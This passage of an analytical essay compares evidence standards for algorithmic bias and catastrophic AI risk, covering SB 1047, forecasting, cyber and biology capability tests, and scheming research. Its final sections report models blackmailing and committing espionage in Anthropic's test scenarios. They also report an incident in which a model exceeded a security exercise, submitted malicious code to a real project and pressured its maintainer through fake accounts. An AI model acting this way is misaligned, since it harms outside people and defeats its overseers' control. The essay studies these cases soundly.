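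Olivier Sylvain expected Trump's executive order on AI to fail in court (*Why Trump's AI EO Will be DOA in Court*, 2025). Civil rights advocates were more worried, and warned that federal policy could keep states from regulating discriminatory AI (Brown, *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front*, 2026). In the essay collection *Our Tech, Our Future* (Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, 2026), Damon Hewitt argues that state law is critical to holding technology companies accountable, which is easier to see now that federal agencies have withdrawn.

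The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies many systems used in hiring, credit, education, public benefits and policing as high-risk. Developers of these systems will have to check their training data for bias, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. The EU has kept these requirements but delayed them from August 2026 to December 2027, according to The AI Downside's *AI Is Screening Your CV — and It Has a Bias Problem* (2026).

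The European Commission proposed the delay because the technical standards companies needed were late and because it wanted to reduce the cost of regulation. Digital rights groups objected that the wider package of changes weakened people's protections. The late standards are a fair reason for a short delay, since companies can't easily follow unfinished standards. In the meantime, Europeans who suspect that a hiring tool is biased have to rely mainly on older anti-discrimination laws and on data protection law.

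### Narayanan's criticism

Some of the harshest assessments of the field come from people who helped build it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan co-wrote the textbook whose chapter on testing describes many of the early audits. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he argues that the movement has been "only minimally effective at preventing harms" from automated decisions.

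Narayanan's main complaint is that researchers chose too narrow a question. Even if COMPAS had wrongly flagged Black and white defendants at the same rate, courts would still have been jailing people for crimes they had not yet committed, and he thinks that practice needs its own debate. Software that accuses people of welfare fraud can also ruin them without discriminating, if they have no way to appeal. The Dutch childcare scandal supports him, because the "all or nothing" repayment rule would have ruined families of any nationality.

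Narayanan also gives the example of hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let independent researchers check whether its product predicts job performance. When reporters digitally added a bookshelf behind a candidate or glasses to the candidate's face, the video interview tool Retorio scored the same video much higher. A tool like this could be useless even if it treated men and women identically.

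Narayanan also thinks that researchers treated political questions as technical ones. In 2016 reporters found that Amazon's free same-day delivery covered white residents at more than twice the rate of Black residents. Amazon attributed its choice of neighbourhoods to cost and efficiency. Narayanan argues that democratic politics should decide how far a company must go to offset a history of segregation. He notes that Solon Barocas warned in 2017 that many fairness measures might be affirmative action in disguise and would meet resistance once people saw them that way. Trump made a similar accusation in his order eight years later.

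He does credit the movement with public scrutiny and legal pressure, and says that Facebook, Amazon and a British police force would not have changed or dropped biased systems without them. The best reply is that any such list will be incomplete, because outsiders may never hear about a disparity that a company finds and fixes before release. If Amsterdam had kept its decision to abandon its welfare model private, there would still have been no victims to count. This makes it hard to prove that the movement was "minimally effective", though it doesn't show that it was very effective.

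The campaigners' choice of question also had practical advantages, because discrimination was already illegal, whereas selling a useless personality test mostly was not. Mary Louis could sue SafeRent under housing law, and the settlement restricted how it scores tenants with vouchers whether or not its scores predict anything. Lawyers also pursued the procedural protections that Narayanan wants, and teachers in Houston and disabled people in Idaho won some of them. His point about durability is stronger, since a movement that relied on agencies to enforce old laws had few alternatives when those agencies stopped.

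### Ochigame's criticism

Rodrigo Ochigame suspects that the narrow focus on mathematics suited the industry. In *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), he describes a "corporate-sponsored field of research" that turns fairness into a mathematical property of algorithms. He argues that while researchers compare definitions of fairness, they leave aside whether the law should restrict technologies such as face recognition at all.

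He compares this with a dispute over insurance in the 1970s, when American civil rights and feminist activists argued that insurers discriminated by setting prices by risk group. The industry answered that each person should pay for their own risk, a principle it called "actuarial fairness" and presented as a technical matter beyond the activists' understanding. By the early 1980s, the industry had defeated their campaign for a federal law requiring insurers to treat men and women alike.

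There is good evidence that companies were close to the research. Birhane and colleagues found industry co-authors on many audit papers. A 2020 study by Abdalla and Abdalla, cited by Casper and colleagues, reported that a large majority of the computer science academics it examined had worked for a big technology company or received money from one. Funding can influence which questions researchers ask, even if they answer them honestly.

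Sponsored research did not always protect the sponsors. Timnit Gebru worked at Microsoft when she and Joy Buolamwini published the error rates of Microsoft's product. The mathematics did not always help companies either. Ochigame himself points out that insurers in the 1970s equated fairness with accurate prediction, whereas today's researchers usually treat the two as separate and often competing. Chouldechova's and Kleinberg's proofs also showed that a vendor cannot satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness, so somebody has to choose between them. Companies can exploit the disagreement over definitions, but they can no longer present one formula as neutral.

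### Compared with human decisions

A biased algorithm could still reduce harm if it replaced people who would have made worse decisions. Sceptics have made this argument since 2014, and the human record is poor, as Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with invented résumés showed.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) made the best-known case for algorithms, using records of defendants arrested in New York City. They trained a model to predict who would miss a court date if released, then simulated replacing the judges with it. Narayanan quotes their finding that the model could have reduced failures to appear, which they counted as crime, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing such failures. It could have done this while also reducing racial disparities.

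This is strong evidence that judges often misjudge risk, but it comes from a simulation in which the model makes the decision. Real judges can ignore a score or combine it with their own prejudices. Models also don't always beat people when officials try them out. Amsterdam's model, for example, did no better than the city's caseworkers.

Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson (2022) asked how much risk justifies jail, a question Kleinberg's team had left to judges and society. They had survey respondents choose between being the victim of a particular crime and spending a given time in jail. The answers implied that even a short stay is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. They concluded that no existing risk tool could identify people who posed such a risk. ProPublica's figures are consistent with this conclusion, since four out of five people whom COMPAS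 flagged as at risk of committing a violent crime did not commit one in the following two years.

The two studies are compatible. An algorithm may choose better than a judge and still send people to jail who should not be there. A county that must detain a fixed number of people might reasonably prefer the algorithm, but one that can change the number should first ask whether it is detaining too many.

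Algorithms also spread mistakes differently from people. A prejudiced manager affects applicants to one company, who can try elsewhere. If many employers buy the same software, it may reject the same person at all of them, a danger raised in Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*. But a company can correct its software for all its customers at once, as Microsoft largely did after *Gender Shades*, which is impossible with thousands of managers. Whether a biased algorithm is worse than the people it replaces therefore depends on its error rate, how many organisations use it, and whether anyone checks it.

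### Winning the argument and keeping the rules

Narayanan recalls that the idea of biased algorithms went from "a fringe notion" to near-consensus within a few years in the mid-to-late 2010s. Helberg's remark shows that the consensus was incomplete, but he was unusual in denying the problem outright. Trump's order attacked the legal standard, Polis worried about costs and intent, and the European Commission pointed to late standards, all of which are compatible with accepting every study in the field.

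Campaigners have also won rules when the statistics supported their opponents. In 1881 American life insurers began charging Black customers more, and defended this with figures showing that Black people died younger on average. Ochigame describes how Julius Chappelle, a Black state representative in Massachusetts, proposed a ban in 1884. Chappelle and his allies persuaded the legislature without having to disprove the figures, by arguing that the past should not determine what Black Americans could achieve in future. Connecticut, Ohio, New York, Michigan and New Jersey later passed similar laws.

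The bias field's most secure protection today is probably Title VII, which only Congress can repeal and which private plaintiffs can enforce without the government's help. The Justice Department's new reading of the law does not bind the courts, which will decide how much of the law survives. Workers who sue will still need evidence of a disparity, and they will have to find more of it themselves.

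## Why catastrophic risk faces a harder demand for evidence

Workers who suspect that hiring software is biased can look for other people it rejected, but people who warn about catastrophic AI risk have no victims to look for because the event they fear has never happened. They mostly worry about misuse and loss of control. Misuse could mean a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen or shut down an electricity grid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chaired the report, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it.

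### How the two kinds of harm differ

Investigators can measure bias because one system makes thousands of similar decisions, whereas a catastrophe may happen only once. Smaller incidents recur, and Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks. But investigators can infer little from the number of small attacks about the chance of one that shuts down a national grid.

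Nobody can name the people who would die in a future AI-assisted pandemic, so reporters have no victims to interview and courts have no plaintiff. The law also offers less guidance than it gave critics of bias, who could rely on existing bans on discrimination and the four-fifths rule. Laws against killing don't settle how much risk of mass deaths a company may take when it releases a model. Most people would reject a 1% chance and almost nobody would worry about one in a trillion, but there is no agreed threshold between the two and no agreed way to measure whether a model exceeds it.

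Organisations can often correct a biased system after it has done harm, as Microsoft did, or compensate its victims, as the Dutch government did. An irreversible loss of human control would leave no opportunity to do either.

These differences change which claims are hard to support with evidence. One documented case was enough to show that algorithmic bias occurs, but people then argued for years about its causes and size. With catastrophic risk, almost everyone agrees that the harm would be large enough to justify action, but they disagree about whether it will occur and whether AI would be the cause.

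### What an uneventful record can show

Statisticians have a simple way to check how much the absence of an AI catastrophe so far should reassure us that AI is fairly safe.

Suppose each trial, such as the release of a new model, independently has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe. The chance of n trials without a catastrophe is then (1−p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5%, so (1−p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1−p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1−p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

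After 300 trials without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the risk of catastrophe per trial is about 1%. If the risk really were 1%, 300 trials would still pass without a catastrophe about 5% of the time, and the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 100 trials would be 63%. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a catastrophe.

The true risk may be well below the bound, since a clean record is also what one would see if the risk were zero. Casper and colleagues mention that the space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986, and that this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Nine flights are too few for the 3/n shortcut, but the full formula gives an upper bound of 28%. Counting all 24 earlier shuttle flights lowers it to 12%. Over the whole programme, two of 135 flights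 ended in disaster, or about 1.5%. The risk was probably far below both bounds, but it was still far higher than an airline passenger would accept.

Even these bounds assume that future trials resemble past ones, but AI developers are trying to make each model more capable than the last. Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control. If they were right, the uneventful years until then contained no relevant trials. With n = 0, the formula gives an upper bound of 100%, so the record is no reason to feel safe about more capable systems or to expect a disaster from them.

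A billion conversations with one model can't be counted as a billion independent trials, because every copy of the model shares the same flaws. A flaw that appears only in unusual circumstances could affect many copies at once.

Bias researchers seldom had too few cases to measure. The false positive rates that ProPublica calculated for COMPAS each had a margin of error of about two percentage points. The gap between Black and white defendants was about ten times that margin, so chance is not a plausible explanation. NIST tested face recognition on more than 18 million photographs. Researchers who study catastrophic AI risk cannot collect a comparable sample of past catastrophes.

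### California's fight over SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risk. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, take reasonable steps to reduce any danger they found, and be able to shut down models in their possession.

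Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' science committee, objected in a letter to Wiener that August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties or creating harmful weapons, but "ample evidence of real-world AI risks like discrimination and misinformation". Ten years earlier, Castro and Korte had listed most such concerns as speculative harms. By 2024, the evidence of discrimination was good enough for Lofgren to use as the standard that catastrophic risk failed to meet.

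She also argued that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". The bill tied a company's legal liability to guidance that the government had not finished writing, and nobody had standard tests for whether a model could cause such harm.

Roll Call (2024) reported that opponents of the bill included Google, the open-source organisation Mozilla and eight California Democrats in Congress. In a further letter, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the speaker of the state assembly that there was "simply a lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law. They proposed controlling the physical tools that people need to make biological and other weapons. These controls would work whether or not an attacker uses AI, but they would do nothing about a loss of control over AI.

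Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, said the bill addressed "very tangible" dangers, such as new pathogens and cyberattacks on the electric grid or the banking system, rather than "existential" threats. He called these tangible dangers well documented, citing warnings from biologists and national security experts, and statements by OpenAI and Anthropic that their own models might contribute to such weapons. Lofgren was asking for evidence of harm, but Wiener offered evidence that models were becoming capable of causing it.

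Wiener also warned that legislators who waited for completely clear standards would never pass any law. He has the better argument about testing, because methods are unlikely to improve if companies aren't required to use them, but Lofgren has the better one about liability, since it is hard to judge a company by a standard that doesn't exist yet.

The bill's supporters included Bengio and Hinton, two of the best-known researchers in the field. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation.

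Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Casper and colleagues quote this line as an argument against acting on harms that nobody has observed, but Newsom also agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He objected mainly to using a model's cost as a measure of danger, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and the bill did not account for whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. He also asked for an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI's capabilities, which would provide evidence about trends that can be gathered before anyone dies.

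### Risk compared with what already exists

Five days before the veto, 17 academics published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They argued that the evidence of a risk should meet a high standard if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy. They recommended studying marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what people can already do with existing technology.

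Suppose a would-be attacker has a one in 1,000 chance of making a pathogen with textbooks and a search engine, and a three in 1,000 chance with a chatbot's help. The chatbot's marginal risk is the difference, two in 1,000. If it only repeats what the attacker could easily find elsewhere, its marginal risk is zero, however alarming its answers look. Like a bias test that changes only the applicant's name, this method compares what happens with what would have happened otherwise. Here, the comparison shows whether AI would be the cause of a harm.

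Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), turned this research method into a condition for passing laws. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), he wrote that governments should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". In its roadmap for federal law, summarised in *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used*, the firm also asks that any new law clearly define marginal risks.

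Casado pointed out that many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and that far more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on security threats. This is good evidence that people can raise the alarm too early but, like any clean record, it is weaker evidence about later models. Casado also defined marginal risk as a "new class of risk", which is a stricter test than the academics proposed. A chatbot that made a familiar kind of attack ten times as likely would pose a large marginal risk by the academics' definition, but might not meet Casado's.

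Casado cited the academics in support, but they asked for more than he did. They expected "significantly more powerful and risky" models in the near future, and wanted an early warning system, more transparency from developers and a plan that matched possible discoveries to policy responses. Casado acknowledged his financial interest in the outcome. Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying "clearly I've got a bias" and that he should have a voice in the debate but not drive it.

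Transformer, a publication about AI policy, observed that many people calling for evidence-based policy doubted catastrophic risk and were implying that policymakers should not act on it until more was known. That description fits Casado better than it fits Bommasani and his co-authors.

### When any policy could be justified

Narayanan and another computer scientist, Sayash Kapoor, have made the most careful case against basing policy on estimates of the probability of catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they go through the ways a forecaster could justify such an estimate to a sceptic.

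A forecaster can estimate a risk by counting similar past events, as a car insurer does, but no past event is similar enough to human extinction caused by AI. A forecaster can also use a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids, though no one has seen one hit, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls with size. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI development and government responses will turn out.

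That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record on other questions, put the chance at 0.38%.

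A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't settle whether to believe their estimate of a catastrophic risk. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster could exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. But such events almost never happen, so under a common scoring method it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better.

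These differences matter because policy depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose a law would halve the chance of a catastrophe that kills a million people. The law would save 5,000 lives on average if that chance is 1%, but only 50 if it is 0.01%. Lawmakers might accept large costs to save 5,000 lives and very small ones to save 50, but they have no way to find out which probability is right.

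The calculation can fail when the harm is extinction. Some people count all the lives that would otherwise exist in the future, which makes the loss so large that even a tiny probability of it outweighs everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a minute chance of eternal punishment outweighs anything they give up by believing. Such reasoning about an unobserved catastrophe can justify almost any policy, including opposite ones. One campaigner could demand a halt to AI because it might kill everyone, while another could demand faster progress because AI might prevent a pandemic that would kill everyone. This is the best reason to insist on evidence, and it applies even if the people giving the warning are honest and well informed.

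There is reason to distrust very small probabilities multiplied by very large losses, but many of the warnings don't depend on them. The experts' 3% estimate may be badly wrong, but it isn't tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI, because a government that limits freedom owes the public an explanation. A company that releases a dangerous model imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, so the company arguably owes them an explanation too.

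Narayanan and Kapoor apply their doubts about forecasting unevenly. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is a forecast about the same unprecedented event, and they leave the argument for it to a later essay. They still want governments to act, and favour policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

### Who produces the evidence

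In February 2025, Casper and colleagues replied to this whole group, from Lofgren to Narayanan and Kapoor. They agree that evidence is essential, but argue that the existing evidence is a skewed sample and that lawmakers who rely on it will consistently miss certain risks.

Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining which of its decisions led to this. Some effects are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can quickly check whether a model makes openly racist remarks, but subtler associations are harder to detect, and effects on a whole society are harder still. If a danger has no precedent, there is no data on it until the first disaster.

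Much of the research also comes from people with a stake in the results. Casper and colleagues note that the original version of the September 2024 statement, by 17 academics, did not disclose that five of them had ties to companies, including Meta and several start-ups. These ties don't refute the statement's argument, but a legislator would have wanted to know about them.

The people who study catastrophic risk are also self-selected. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that researchers often enter the field because they already believe AI will transform the world, and that the AI safety community reinforces its members' fears. Biased evidence may therefore lead lawmakers to underestimate or overestimate the risk, and they can't tell which just from knowing that the evidence is biased.

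Casper and colleagues also compare the demand for more evidence with tactics that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used to delay regulation. They print three statements that are hard to tell apart and invite readers to guess the subject of each. One comes from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from a 1990 article against climate action, and the third from Lofgren and other members of Congress writing about SB 1047.

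The resemblance shows that people can misuse a request for evidence, but honest people with good reasons for doubt would use the same words. The tobacco case also differs from catastrophic AI risk because cigarette companies were disputing harms that researchers had already counted. The California working group discussed below recounts that by 1954 a study had found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. Tobacco is therefore a closer precedent for companies' denials of bias than for doubts about a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

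Fossil fuels are a better comparison, because scientists predicted much of the damage before anyone could observe it. Oil companies' own researchers later forecast global warming fairly accurately, while the companies emphasised uncertainty in public. But those researchers relied on well-understood physics, and Narayanan and Kapoor say forecasts of AI risk have no comparable foundation.

The most useful part of Casper and colleagues' reply distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it, for instance by making them document their risk assessments. Too little evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a poor reason to postpone a rule meant to produce evidence, because without the rule there may never be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, which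 supports a similar conclusion. The two sides therefore disagree more about restricting AI than about gathering information. SB 1047 was difficult partly because it combined both kinds of rule, requiring developers to test models and to act on the results.

### Evidence other than observed harm

After his veto, Newsom asked three academics to prepare a report on how California should govern advanced AI. Several signatories of the September 2024 statement worked on it, including Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that policymakers should consider evidence from simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries, as well as from harms that have already occurred.

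The California report gives the example of a nuclear weapon, which nobody needs to see explode to know that it would cause extensive harm. This is a good answer to anyone who will accept only documented victims, but it doesn't show that predictions about AI are as reliable as predictions about a bomb, whose energy physicists could calculate. The report's example of the early internet is a closer parallel. Researchers had warned about weak security since the 1970s, and they were right, even though no one could have given a precise probability of harm. In 1988 a graduate student's program spread out of control and disabled or slowed thousands of computers. By the time the danger was obvious, the insecure design was hard to replace.

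The California group saw the evidence on catastrophic risk as incomplete but growing, and reported that it had grown even between their March 2025 draft and the final version in June. Like Casper and colleagues, they concluded that governments should create ways to learn more. They also said they were not accusing AI companies of having the same motives as tobacco or oil companies.

Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI's capabilities change quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Bengio and colleagues' mandate excludes policy advice, so they don't recommend a solution.

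A legislature can repeal a bad law, although the companies that benefit from it may resist, but nobody can undo a pandemic. This is a reason to act earlier than one would for an ordinary product. The reason is strongest for measures that impose little burden, because a burdensome one could also do lasting damage, for example by delaying a medical treatment.

### Why some bias researchers called extinction risk hypothetical

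Some of the strongest objections to claims of catastrophic AI risk came from people whose own warnings sceptics had once dismissed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. The letter cited *Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Gebru had also co-written *Gender Shades*.

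In a statement responding to the letter that month, the four agreed with some of its proposals, such as labelling synthetic media, but said that its focus on "hypothetical risks" ignored harms that AI was already causing. Their examples included the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose how they built their systems and to hold the companies responsible for the results.

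Their view came up in the dispute over SB 1047 the following year, when Lofgren and Eshoo cited Bender's October 2023 testimony to Congress. They said it contradicted many of the assumptions behind the bill.

The warnings about bias and catastrophic risk differ in real ways, although it looks inconsistent for bias researchers to use the word that others had used against them. When Barocas and Selbst wrote about data mining in 2014, employers and lenders were already using it, the St George's case had shown that a program could copy human prejudice, and anyone could test for the problem by submitting enough invented résumés. The open letter warned about systems that did not exist yet. It was reasonable in 2023 to ask for more evidence about those systems, and to want regulators to deal first with the harm AI was already doing to people.

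The four also argued, reasonably, that when a company talks about what a future machine might do, it can draw attention away from its responsibility for its current decisions and may make its product sound more powerful than it is.

Present harms are not evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely, however. They can support an argument about priorities, but that argument assumes that attention to one kind of harm comes at the expense of the other, and the evidence on this is mixed. Wiener answered Lofgren with a list of nine other AI bills that California was considering, and Newsom said that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the month before his veto. But most of the bills on Wiener's list concerned deepfakes and other AI-generated content, and only one dealt with automated decisions about people. Bengio and colleagues covered bias in 2025 but dropped it from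 the 2026 edition of their report to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems. They expected other bodies, including a United Nations panel, to cover bias.

The two groups of researchers also overlap. Deborah Raji, who retested the *Gender Shades* companies, helped write the California report. Narayanan reviewed a draft of it and was a senior adviser to Bengio's team.

Bias researchers who ask for a specific mechanism for catastrophic risk, and for tests that could prove it wrong, are asking for what their own field could offer in 2014. If they ask for documented victims before anyone acts, they are applying the standard that Castro and Korte once applied to bias research.

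## Whether tests, demonstrations and near misses can stand in for precedent

Some bias researchers ask for tests that could prove a warning of catastrophe wrong, and some such tests already exist. Companies and governments test whether models can do dangerous things, and experimenters set up situations in which models behave harmfully. Since July 2026 there have also been real incidents to study. For all this evidence, as in an audit, investigators must name the system, say what they compared it with, and connect the result to harm outside the test. *Gender Shades* did the first two well, but its error rates couldn't show how often face recognition led to a wrongful arrest, and the gap between test results and real harm is much wider for catastrophic risk.

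### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model but kept it from the general public because of what the company described as a leap in hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic relied on capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous before any harm has occurred, rather than responding to a damaging attack.

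The restriction made the claim hard to check. A sceptic quoted in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, by the AI critic Gary Marcus, complained that "you can't evaluate it yourself". The British government's AI Security Institute did have access, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up" over earlier ones. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the Institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

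That June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review separates two skills that an attacker needs: finding a flaw in software and turning a known flaw into a working attack. For the second skill, Epoch AI combined about 15 tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models equally capable, partly because they looked at an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several older tests.

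The evidence on finding flaws was weaker, though it looked more dramatic. At 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so people were also searching much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a widely audited piece of software, had reportedly used several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

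An investigator could separate the effect of the model from the effect of the money by giving an older model the same budget and code. Obermeyer and colleagues made a similar comparison when they retrained a health-care algorithm and changed only what it predicted. Without a comparison between models, the evidence supports Anthropic's claim about attacks better than its claim about finding flaws.

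Neither finding shows how much damage criminals would have done with the model. Sceptics noted that GPT-5.5 had come out without a catastrophe, but Epoch AI found it less capable than the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic restricted. Epoch AI expected that wide access to such models would force organisations to repair flaws much faster or suffer many more successful attacks. This forecast concerns the behaviour of attackers and defenders, which the tests did not cover. The restriction also made the forecast harder to check, because a few months without a surge in attacks could mean either that the restriction had worked or that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger.

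### A trial in a biology laboratory

A model can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, but a person has to do the physical work of making a pathogen. High scores on written biology tests are therefore an uncertain guide to how much a model would help an attacker. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured how help from LLMs affected novices' work in a real laboratory.

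The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with certain safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks without human guidance. Together the tasks modelled the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

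The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

| Share completing the core tasks | AI models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Observed | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without them. The difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

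So few people succeeded that the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. If two more people in the AI group had finished, it would have done better than the other group. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible both with models cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters and with models more than doubling them. Hong and colleagues calculated that if the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

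Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the other group, a gap that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached each of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, except one. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

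This study comes close to measuring marginal risk in the way Bommasani and his co-authors asked for in 2024, because the comparison group already had the internet. It is also a corrective to written tests, since both the planners and the forecasters expected models to more than double the success rate. One of the two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by AI companies, which had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

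The trial is a poor guide to how often an attacker would succeed. Participants worked in an equipped laboratory on separate tasks, some of them simplified, whereas an attacker would have to obtain materials, set up the laboratory and complete the whole process. On the other hand, a trained biologist might get more out of a model than a novice can. Companies have also released several generations of models since 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. A government that wanted such evidence about current models would have to repeat the trial regularly, and the models tested would already be old by the time each result was published.

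### A laboratory demonstration and its critics

Capability evaluations don't show whether a model would do something harmful that nobody had asked for. In 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which describes experiments that gave models freedom to act and put obstacles in the way of their goals. In one scenario, a model could use blackmail to stop something that was about to happen. Models from every major provider that Anthropic tested would at least sometimes do things such as blackmail or corporate espionage, and in extreme scenarios would take actions that could lead to death. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's statement that the company knew of no such case in real use.

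Models from several companies resorted to blackmail, so the behaviour was not a fault in one product. But Anthropic designed the scenarios to see whether models would cause harm, so the share of models that resort to blackmail in them can't be used to estimate how often models would do it in an ordinary office, where the same circumstances may seldom arise.

Some of the sharpest criticism of this kind of research came from researchers at AISI, a government body that tests AI for danger. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares studies of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with 1970s research on whether apes could learn human language. It argues that the ape researchers attributed human traits to animals too readily, relied too much on anecdote and description, and lacked a strong theory. It urges researchers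 on scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

The first complaint could be made about Anthropic's statement that the harmful behaviour came from "deliberate strategic reasoning". The statement assumes that the text a model produces before acting reliably explains why it acted. The model might instead be continuing a story in which blackmail is the obvious next event. Experimenters can test some of these explanations by removing the obstacle, or making the harmful action useless, and checking whether the model still takes that action.

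The comparison with apes is less damaging to the claim that harmful behaviour occurs. Whether a chimpanzee's gesture counts as language depends on what the animal meant by it, but a blackmail message can harm its recipient whatever produced it. One well-recorded example is therefore enough to show that a model can send such a message. Summerfield and colleagues' objection is stronger when researchers use examples to predict what models will do in other situations, because that requires a theory, or at least experiments that vary the circumstances.

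AISI later had a real event to base such experiments on. In July 2026 it gave Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, a security exercise on a simulated network with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AI Security Institute's cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) said the incident was serious but caused no real-world harm.

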